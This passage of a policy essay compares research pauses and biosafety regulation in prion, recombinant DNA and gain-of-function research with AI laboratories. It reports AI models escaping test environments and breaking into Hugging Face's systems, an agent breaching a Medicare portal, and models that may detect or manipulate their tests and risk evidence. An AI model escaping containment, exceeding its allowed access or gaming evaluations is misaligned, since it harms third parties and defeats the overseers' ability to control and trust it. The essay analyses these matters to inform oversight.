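Emilys made a more specific criticism in its letter, which the research ministry's safety committee, FS-SSCT MESR, attached to its own opinions. The guide did not mention prions that researchers make from PrP grown in bacteria. According to the letter, an INRAE manager told the association in July 2022 that this material could not be infectious. Early the next year, INRAE's two prion teams released a paper in which such material infected all the mice that received hamster or mouse versions of the protein, and about 90 per cent of those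 that received the human version. The researchers had engineered these mice to make hamster PrP, so the result does not show that the material can infect people. But other groups had been making infectious prions this way since 2004, and the guide should have covered the possibility that the material was infectious. An auditor who checks a laboratory against a guide is unlikely to notice a hazard that the guide omits.

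The inspectors had expected the guide to need a new version every three months in the first year. In January 2024, the Intersyndicale de la FS-SSCT du MESR complained in *Préventions des risques liés aux prions infectieux* (2024) that nobody had changed the guide since February 2022. The unions also said they had repeatedly asked which laboratories had restarted but never received a list.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

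In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread. Berg postponed the experiment.

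In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The delay was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The group also called for an international meeting early the next year.

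Nobody had fallen ill, and there had been no accident. The people who asked for the pause were among those who most wanted to do the experiments. No government enforced it, but scientists generally kept to it.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated danger, but that a few experiments, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, should still wait. They also agreed to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, a new precaution that would protect people even if a technician made a mistake. No suitable strain existed yet, and producing one took more than a year, so some experiments had to wait longer than others. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American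 funder of medical research, issued rules for the scientists it supported.

The NIH began relaxing those rules within three years. Specialists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut and would be very hard to turn into a germ that causes epidemics. NIH researchers had also tested the original fear in a maximum-containment laboratory, by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. These mice became infected with the virus far less readily than mice given the virus itself, and usually not at all. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed only ordinary precautions or were exempt.

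James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later came to think the alarm had been a mistake. In hindsight the hazard seems to have been small, but the best evidence for that came from experiments scientists did after 1974, partly because the pause had made them take the question seriously. They also had an advantage over prion researchers, because a mouse can show signs of a viral infection within weeks. A fairer criticism of Asilomar is that the participants were mostly judging their own field, and the organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

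### The American funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

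The government's own pause followed in October 2014, after a series of federal laboratory accidents unrelated to the ferret experiments. The White House halted funding for selected gain-of-function work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

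Funding was to resume once the government had adopted a policy for judging such research. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and that December the health department set up a pre-funding review for projects likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could start a pandemic. By then the pause had lasted three years and two months. No other department set up a similar review.

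So officials knew from the start that the pause would end once they had a procedure. They could adopt one without finding out how dangerous the experiments were, and they largely did. The NIH commissioned a long risk assessment, but in 2025 the Congressional Research Service still found that there was no single database of laboratory accidents and that public data on them were hard to obtain. Some researchers doubt that any assessment can settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because the data are missing and people differ in how much risk they will accept. Others reply that engineers and regulators in other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data.

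People also disagreed about which research the pause covered. In an NIH-funded project, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology took spike proteins, which coronaviruses use to attach to cells, from eight bat viruses and put them into another bat virus. They showed that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics think the pause should have covered this work. Defenders answer that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. The NIH reportedly decided that the work did not meet the definition.

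### The suspension of 2025 and the policy of 2026

A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it was due, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until the replacement was ready, which took more than 14 months.

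U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, ends federal support for some of this work permanently. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition. Research loses its funding if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society:

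1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
2. weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
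7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

A project that merely "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes can still receive funding. The researcher and a committee at their institution first assess its risks and benefits, then a single independent body decides whether it belongs in the prohibited group. That body should normally report within 90 days.

An unexpected result can move an experiment into the prohibited group, so researchers also have to keep checking their work. If the experiment may now be prohibited, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal funding for up to five years.

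Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules depended on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy depends on what an experiment might cause. This closes a gap, because a list cannot include an agent that nobody has made yet. But for a researcher, checking a list is much easier than deciding whether a risk is "substantial". ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness office, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules.

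One of those supporters is the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article republished by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, quotes him as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to discourage all research related to infectious disease.

The penalties make Gronvall's worry plausible, whatever the policy was intended to do. A researcher who refers a harmless project for review may lose 90 days, while one who fails to report a prohibited result may lose five years of funding. Counting only lost time, a one in twenty chance of the full penalty is as bad as a certain 90-day delay. Many researchers will therefore either refer harmless projects, which could swamp the review body, or avoid the subject.

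The 2025 suspension continued after the policy appeared and now lasts until the funding agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the review body exists. 虎嗅网 reported that 40 projects were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some involved antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

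### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. From 20 September to 1 October, the company also halted training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

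OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the safeguards now in force. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, continually tests the barriers around them and can halt them quickly through a central system. It also requires a written argument that a model is safe, and a review before staff or the public can use it.

The second pause lasted 11 days, compared with 13 months for the French one. The difference does not prove that OpenAI was careless, because engineers can check immediately whether a model can reach the internet, whereas nobody can check whether a technician has caught a prion disease. But finding out why a model got past a barrier, and whether it would try again, probably takes longer than repairing the barrier.

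### Did it matter who set the conditions, and when?

| Pause | Announced at the start | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Wait for better knowledge of the hazards or a way to contain them; meet within a year | 7 months | Agreement at Asilomar on precautions |
| US funding pause, 2014 | Wait for a new policy | 3 years 2 months | A review process at the health department |
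| French prion research, 2021 | Three months, with no condition | 13 months at the first INRAE laboratory | An external audit and a decision by INRAE |
| US suspension, 2025 | Wait for a new policy | More than 16 months | Still in force in September 2026 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Safeguards described in November, after the restart | 11 days | OpenAI resumed the work |

The recombinant DNA pause was the shortest of the first four, and it had a broad condition for resuming and a date for discussing that condition. Five cases are too few to show that setting conditions early shortens a pause, especially since Berg and his colleagues had asked to delay only two kinds of experiment. But biologists who wanted to resume could work toward meeting the condition by designing a weaker bacterium or measuring how well an existing one survived in the gut, whereas a virologist whose funding stopped in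 2014 could do very little to speed up a government policy.

In France, the lack of conditions for restarting delayed laboratories at first. They could review their own safety measures from July 2021, but they did not know until January 2022 what they would have to prove. The first INRAE team then took another seven months to prepare, pass its audit and reopen.

The French conditions were also specific enough for staff to hold their employer to them. INRAE had appointed a prion safety officer at Jouy-en-Josas who dealt directly with the head of the research centre. But according to Emilys, INRAE refused to follow the inspectors' first recommendation, which was to separate authority over safety from authority over research at every level of the institution. Emilys says the restart went ahead against the unions' advice, while INRAE says the staff safety committees abstained. Staff opinion could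 not block the restart in any case. The head of each research body appointed the auditors and made the final decision, so a laboratory could reopen while its institution and its staff still disagreed about whether it had met the conditions.

This weakness is hard to avoid when the people who know the work best also want to resume it. An outside regulator could have refused permission, but France had no body with that power over prion research. The staff representatives had wanted the government to add prions to its list of highly dangerous microbes and toxins, which would have brought stricter controls. When the government did not, they asked for independent experts to inspect the laboratories every year or two.

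Conditions are also less useful if the person who sets them can change them. American researchers whose projects stopped in May 2025 could expect a decision once the new policy was ready. When it arrived, they learned that they would have to wait for two more things. The extra wait made sense because the body that would review their projects did not exist yet, but the government could have set it up while writing the policy.

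OpenAI's August pause had a fixed length, which is easy to plan around but doesn't guarantee that anyone has solved the problem by the end. In the September case, a list of safeguards in force in November doesn't show which ones the company had required before it restarted. Outsiders could judge a restart more easily if a company published its conditions for restarting on the day it stopped.

### What pauses gain and what they cost

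The French pause is the clearest example of the gains from stopping research. For two years after Jaumain's death, the laboratories kept working while officials inspected them, and they did not produce the guide that the first inspectors recommended. Once research stopped, every team leader had a reason to finish the guide quickly. The five institutions had to compare their practices, and inspectors could question staff who were not rushing to complete an experiment. In Horizons' *Moratorium in prion research*, the French biologist Ronald Melki called the pause "the right way to go in the circumstances".

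The moratorium probably prevented very few infections directly. Two French prion workers are known to have caught the disease in the 25 years between the BSE crisis and the moratorium. At that rate, 13 months without research would prevent about 0.09 infections. A guide that made the work half as dangerous would prevent the same number in 26 months and would keep preventing them afterwards. The true rate may be higher, because people infected since 2010 may not have symptoms yet. But a higher rate would raise both figures by the same proportion, so most of the benefit still has to come from what laboratories do differently after they reopen.

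None of this was known in July 2021. Nobody could explain the second infection, so any technique in daily use might have caused it, and others might already have been infected the same way. A manager who let the work continue would have been asking staff to accept a danger nobody could describe. This was a good reason to stop everything for a few weeks, but it became weaker in the autumn, when investigators found the record of Costes's cut in 2005.

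However, a long pause means lost research and skills. A technician on a two-year contract would have lost more than half of it to the French moratorium. If experienced people leave, the laboratory reopens with beginners, who probably have more accidents. To address this, some French laboratories held practice runs before restarting, which took few resources and would be sensible after any long break.

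The harm from stopping research also depends on how precisely officials choose what to stop. The 1974 letter covered two kinds of experiment, and most biologists could carry on with their work. The American suspension of 2025 included tuberculosis projects whose potential to start a pandemic seems low. If those projects turn out to be harmless, suspending them was a false alarm of the kind described earlier, and patients may wait longer for better treatments as a result.

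Opponents of pauses often argue that the work will move elsewhere. How much this matters depends on who is in danger. A prion researcher mainly endangers herself and her colleagues, so the French moratorium protected French staff whatever other countries did. A virus that escapes from a laboratory in any country can start a pandemic, so a pause in one country removes only that country's share of the risk. If a third of the paused experiments move to laboratories where accidents are three times as likely, the total risk is the same as before.

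American policy is open to this objection because it works mainly through federal funding. According to a 2023 estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service, the private sector conducts about a quarter of US research on human pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety, and that federal rules generally do not cover private research unless it involves certain listed agents and toxins. The 2026 policy requires institutions that take federal money to report any privately funded work of this kind once a year. It only encourages companies that take none to follow similar procedures, though refusing may count against them if they later apply for a grant. According to the policy, stopping research outside these funding rules would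 require Congress to pass a law.

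## Comparing AI laboratories with biological laboratories

People who write about AI safety often borrow ideas from biology. Some commentators call a model's escape from its test environment a lab leak. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, based its graded safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for microbes. Researchers have suggested licensing AI developers much as the United States licenses laboratories that keep anthrax. These arguments by analogy assume that what held in one case will hold in another because the two share relevant features. British officials argued the same way about scrapie and BSE, with poor results, so it helps to have a test for such arguments.

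### What makes an analogy a good argument

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the source and the less familiar one the target. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of a source into three groups: those the target shares, those it lacks, and those nobody has checked yet. An analogy is useful because it suggests what to expect in the unchecked group. But Hesse also pointed out that shared features support a prediction only if they have some causal connection with the predicted feature.

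Paul Bartha developed a stricter test in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). Anyone who argues from one case to another has to explain how the shared features produced the result in the first case, and give some reason to think the same connection could exist in the second. The argument fails if the cases differ in something the connection depends on, but other differences don't weaken it, however many there are. For example, BSE and scrapie damaged the brain in similar ways, but that similarity didn't explain why scrapie hadn't infected people, so it was no reason to expect BSE to be harmless to them.

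Writing about how to govern AI draws especially often on nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that make this comparison and found that many do not try to copy nuclear policy. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry between countries developing AI. Others use the comparison to identify policies that would fail for AI. Several, for example, consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency and conclude that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Others cite the radical plans of the 1940s, such as giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work, to show that ambitious proposals can be taken seriously.

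Hatz argues that these uses do not require AI and nuclear technology to be very similar, so critics who list the differences miss much of the comparison's value. The argument is convincing for warnings, because a difference can be the reason a policy would fail. It is less convincing for the radical plans. The Soviet Union rejected international control, so the history shows that governments discussed the idea but not that it would work.

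The proposal to control AI chips as governments control uranium is a good case for applying Bartha's test. Uranium controls slow the spread of nuclear weapons because bomb-makers need a scarce material that inspectors can detect. Training an advanced model also takes scarce hardware, which only a few companies produce. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. A trained model is also a file, so a thief can copy it and get the benefit of the training without the chips used to train it. Chip controls might therefore slow the training of new models but would do less to prevent the theft of existing ones.

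### Safety levels for microbes and for models

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, and level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic put off defining level 4. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

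Biosafety levels are useful because biologists usually know how an agent infects people and can choose barriers to match. The standard American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, tells staff to consider five factors. Each has a rough counterpart for an AI model, but most of the counterparts are hard to measure:

| Factor for a microbe | Rough counterpart for a model | Can anyone measure it? |
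|---|---|---|
| How readily it infects people | How readily the model gets round its safeguards | Only by testing, and the model may recognise the test |
| How severe the disease is | How much harm the model could do, or help someone do | Partly, by testing its abilities |
| How easily it spreads | How easily the model could end up running somewhere else | Partly, by attacking the company's own security |
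| What staff will do with it | What tools, data and permissions staff give the model | Yes, because the company decides |
| Where it came from | How the company trained the model | The company has records, but they do not show how the model will behave |

The manual also advises staff to take stricter precautions with an uncharacterised agent than may turn out to be necessary. An agent closely related to one that needs level 4 must be handled at level 4 until there is enough data to confirm or change that. A laboratory can therefore begin studying an unfamiliar virus safely, as long as the virus's relatives are a reasonable guide to its hazards, level 4 contains it, and the experiments give reliable results.

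Anthropic has followed the manual's general advice. In May 2025 it applied level 3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might carry out sabotage.

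In this comparison, earlier AI models correspond to the related virus. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this partly on the company's experience with previous models. The report also lists reasons this argument could fail, including that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, experience with earlier models may be as poor a guide to new ones as scrapie was to BSE.

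The other two conditions are harder to meet. Biologists can fall back on level 4 because decades of experience suggest that it contains the worst agents they know, whereas AI companies have no containment with a comparable record. A microbe also doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It adds that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, reviewers should consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. The August report already includes a review of its risk assessment by Claude, so readers must decide how far to trust a model's judgment of the risks from AI, a problem with no equivalent in microbiology.

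Anthropic could borrow the idea that precautions should increase with danger, because it makes sense for almost any hazard. But AI researchers do not yet have the kind of knowledge that lets a biologist choose the right precaution.

### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic has since moved away from fixed levels. It still uses the levels to name its existing safeguards, but it no longer lists the controls that more capable future models would need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue, for example that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

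The new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, also ended the unconditional commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. In its view, if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

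Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other circumstances, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

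These promises may rarely apply. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in either situation, and companies do not usually tell competitors how advanced their unreleased models are.

A biosafety level does not depend on what competitors do. A virologist working with a dangerous flu virus cannot move from level 3 to level 2 just because a laboratory abroad has done so. Anthropic's argument applies to her too, because her caution does not stop viruses from escaping from other laboratories. But she cannot act on it, because a regulator, a funder or her own institution can stop her work. Many of her competitors also face similar rules.

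Biosafety levels work partly because outsiders enforce them, which Anthropic could not replicate on its own. Its policy also calls governance by third parties the best way to implement its recommendations. Without outside enforcement, the company can rewrite its own commitments, and it published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some revisions tightened oversight, such as the one in April 2026 that gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

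Ending the commitment has not stopped Anthropic from pausing. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), although he wants to slow development down. A pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from training new models or using them internally, and an escape can happen at either stage.

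### Lessons from the select agent programme

Biological regulation often covers research as well as finished products. In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) looked for lessons for AI regulation in the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who in the United States may work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. They chose this field because its regulators face some of the same difficulties that AI regulators would: the risks are hard to forecast, the science moves quickly, and research can cause harm before there is a product to sell.

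A laboratory must register with the programme before it can hold a listed agent. The FBI checks the people involved. Inspectors visit before registration and at each renewal, every three years, and also make unannounced visits. In 2016 about 300 organisations were registered, and the programme had by then suspended or revoked about ten registrations. By late 2021 it had also prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments.

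Anderson-Samways and Acharya take these figures as signs that the programme has reduced risk. Inspectors found serious violations and acted on them, but the figures don't measure how many infections or thefts this prevented. The study's most favourable judgement, that licensing is very effective, came from interviews with three former officials. They had worked with the programme as inspectors, so they knew it well but were hardly neutral.

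The study also found two weaknesses. First, the programme regulates a list of agents already known to be dangerous. A list is clear and easy to inspect against, but it leaves out pathogens that someone might engineer, which could pose the greatest danger. The study found several proposals to assess risks case by case, but none had taken effect. Second, the government created the rules largely in response to terrorist incidents involving known agents, and the study found no sign of efforts under the programme to anticipate new ones.

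Canada handles new pathogens better, according to Anderson-Samways and Acharya. Anyone there doing potentially dangerous work, including work on newly engineered pathogens, needs a licence and must assess the risks and plan how to control them. Canada also applies stricter rules to a list of known dangerous agents. This approach is incomplete because experts may disagree about how dangerous a pathogen would be if nobody has made it yet.

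By Bartha's test, the warning about lists applies to AI better than the good news about licensing does. A list of known dangers leaves out unknown ones in any field, so the argument holds even if models don't resemble microbes. Anthropic reached the same conclusion on its own and, in October 2024, stopped committing to specific tests in advance because such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary.

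The programme's success, however, may depend on features of biology that AI lacks. Inspectors can visit a few hundred buildings and look in the freezers, and the government has been able to hire microbiologists. Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledge that the government may struggle to hire AI experts, and that some of their "lessons for AI" do not rest on evidence from the programme. AI specialists already had reasons to support licensing, for instance, and the programme is an example of how it might work.

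Replacing a list with case-by-case arguments also has a drawback. An inspector can see whether a laboratory has the required ventilation, but judging a safety argument takes expertise and leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Under its policy, the chief executive and a designated officer usually decide whether an assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

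Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend using lists for known dangers and risk assessment for uncertain ones. They suggest that when nobody can yet assess a risk reliably, AI development may need to slow or pause until someone can. Most laboratories and companies would prefer to submit an uncertain assessment and carry on, so a regulator who followed this advice would need the power to refuse permission.

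### Escapes and the duty to report them

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and five days later it emerged that there was no human attacker, according to The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026). Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. An OpenAI employee told him that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. In April, Anthropic disclosed an incident in which one of its researchers received an email from a model that should not have been able to send it.

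OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the July incident. Booth explains that laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version legislators passed would have covered the incident, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

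The select agent rules are much stricter. A laboratory must report any release of a listed agent outside its containment, even if nobody falls ill, because a harmless release can reveal a fault before the same fault causes a disaster. French prion laboratories needed to record minor cuts for the same reason, and it applies equally to software. Ortega, one of the researchers whose work Hatz reviewed, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report. Otherwise, they have to decide just after something embarrassing has happened.

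### Rasmussen's satire

*Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), a satire by the virologist Angela Rasmussen, retells the year's AI incidents as virus leaks. She wrote it in October, partly because AI companies had been warning the public about dangerous biology. In the satire, a novel virus escapes from Lab 1 and infects a rival laboratory, and another reaches Europe. Lab 1 admits this only when its rivals are about to report it. Lab 2 also leaks a virus, and boasts about how dangerous its viruses are. Later, one of Lab 1's viruses infects the Australian government.

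An imaginary member of the public responds to each episode, at first wanting an investigation, then stricter regulation, and eventually concluding that the scientists should not be regulating themselves. Rasmussen points out that real virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. "We do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks," she writes.

In the Australian episode, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026. Information Age reported that the government did not hear about it until September.

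Her main argument passes Bartha's test because it does not require a model to behave like a virus. Virus laboratories need outside oversight because an accident can harm people who had no say in the work, and because the laboratory has reasons to play it down. Both reasons also apply to AI companies. But the satire's use of words like "outbreak" implies that AI incidents spread as viruses do, by multiplying in a new host and then infecting others, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face was more like a burglary.

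The satire also overstates how well biology is regulated. Outside oversight did not prevent the escapes at Birmingham and Pirbright, and most American federal rules do not apply to privately funded research. Virologists still face far more outside oversight than AI developers do, so her complaint about a double standard is fair. But that oversight has gaps that AI regulators should try not to copy.

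### AI warnings and the gain-of-function dispute

In *Regulate or die!* (2026), the medical historian Mark Honigsbaum suggests that warnings about AI echo the dispute over gain-of-function research. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei and other AI executives called for regulation. Amodei had described five cases in which researchers used Claude in work on modifying viruses. Some biologists thought he was overreacting. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, said that many of the examples were "just basic research" and worried that a private company could decide which research should go ahead. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judged the overall effect on biosecurity modest for now.

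Honigsbaum declines to say whether the broader prophecies of AI doom are overblown. He thinks the danger of biological weapons is real but people may exaggerate it, and that the absence of a disaster so far does not prove there will never be one.

Most of his essay is about the possibility that someone could use AI to help make a dangerous virus. This causal claim does not depend on any analogy between AI and biology. Critics could accept that AI makes biological attacks easier and still think an AI company is nothing like a virus laboratory, or they could reject the causal claim and accept the analogy. The sceptical biologists' comments are mainly about misuse, so they are little evidence about whether companies can contain their own models.

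Gain-of-function research is also a weak basis for predicting what AI will do. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, critics mainly fear that an experiment could accidentally start a pandemic, and some believe this happened in Wuhan, though nobody has established that it did. An analogy needs a known outcome, and the most important one here is disputed. The Birmingham and Pirbright cases better support arguments about escapes, because official inquiries traced the infections to laboratory strains.

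But the dispute does offer a lesson about regulation. The Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* defends the comparison on the grounds that AI has already had its own lab leaks, and argues for guardrails without a ban. This argument does not depend on how Covid began. In 2025 the United States still had no single database of laboratory accidents, so people who disagreed about the risk had few figures to examine. AI companies could avoid the same problem by sharing their incident records with a regulator now.

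### Which differences matter

Perhaps the most obvious difference between a virus and an AI model is how fast they can be copied. If each infected person infects two others after five days, it takes 100 days to reach a million new infections in a single round. A computer can copy a model's files in minutes. But a large model needs expensive specialised chips to run, while a virus can multiply in any susceptible person. An escaped model could therefore spread to many places quickly but run in only a few of them.

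Fast copying strengthens the comparison as an argument for containment, because preventing an escape matters even more if it could spread within minutes. But fast copying also weakens any plan that relies on responding afterwards. Public health officials can trace an infected person's contacts because they usually have days before those contacts infect others, and responders should not expect that much time with software.

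The ability to plan is a more serious difference. A virus leaks out if there is a gap where it happens to be, whereas a model that can plan may search for one. Suppose a containment system has 1,000 possible weak points, each with a one in a thousand chance of being faulty. If a virus comes into contact with ten of them, the chance that at least one is faulty is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

A capable model might be able to try all 1,000, and then the chance is

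1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The figures are invented, and real faults are not independent of one another. But the figures show why a barrier with a good record against microbes may be a poor model for containing AI.

People who defend the comparison can reply that biological laboratories also have to guard against people who plan. The select agent programme requires a security plan against theft as well as a safety plan against infection, and the FBI checks staff because of the security risk. An AI company may learn more from how a laboratory limits what one untrustworthy employee could do than from its ventilation. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends restricting what models can access, reviewing the code they write and monitoring how staff use them. However, a model may work faster than any employee, and a company may run thousands of copies with the same flaw.

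AI developers also know less about their hazard than virologists do. Virologists can often say how a virus spreads and roughly how large a dose infects someone, but AI developers have no equivalent figures for misaligned behaviour. This difference undermines any argument that AI safety levels will work because biosafety levels do. It weakens the case for regulation in *Catching bugs* much less, since *Catching bugs* uses biology as an example because the risks from engineered pathogens are also uncertain.

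Oversight can support or weaken the comparison, depending on the argument. Citing biosafety levels as proof that a company can manage its own risks leaves out the inspectors, who may be a large part of why the levels work. Rasmussen sees the lack of equivalent inspectors in AI as the problem that the comparison exposes.

Amodei writes that Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, independent experts who have access similar to an employee's, and he wants legislation to include them. The inspectors of Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory lacked such access, and he understated to them how much work he was doing. An evaluator who works inside a company should be harder to mislead. But the inspectors knew that Bedson's facilities fell below their standards, and the work continued. If evaluators find a similar problem at an AI company, someone will need the authority to stop the work.

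## Comparing AI training with prion disease

Some writers compare AI training to prion disease. One comparison likens training models on other models' output to feeding cattle to cattle. Another treats misalignment as a prion and safety training as an autoclave that fails to remove it. Researchers have since run experiments that bear on both comparisons, so each claim can be checked.

### Training models on the output of other models

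Synthetic data are text or images that a model produced. Some developers train new models on them deliberately, because the supply of good human writing is limited. Others do so unknowingly, because they collect data from the web, which now contains a great deal of AI output. If each model learns from the output of the one before, errors can build up over generations.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) named the resulting decline Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, "by analogy to mad cow disease". Autophagy means eating oneself. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* explains that the name refers to feeding cows the processed remains of other cows.

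The decline can happen even if no model makes an obvious mistake. For example, a simple model might learn only the average and variance (spread) of 100 numbers, then generate 100 new numbers for the next model to learn from. A sample of 100 often misses extreme values, and later models cannot learn about values missing from their data. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero, while the average drifts at random. With 100 numbers per generation, the variance typically halves about every 70 generations, and with 1,000 numbers, about every 700.

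Developers often speed up this loss of variance by favouring a model's most typical outputs, which tend to look better. If doing so cuts the variance by a fifth each generation, the expected variance after *t* generations is 0.8ᵗ of the original, or about 11 per cent after ten.

The team tested three versions of the loop with image generators. In the harshest version, the first model learned from 70,000 photographs of faces, and each later model learned only from the pictures made by the model before it. Faint cross-hatching appeared on the faces and grew stronger, and the damage was obvious within five generations. A similar loop with handwritten digits produced illegible images by the tenth generation. When the researchers favoured typical outputs, the digits stayed readable but became almost identical.

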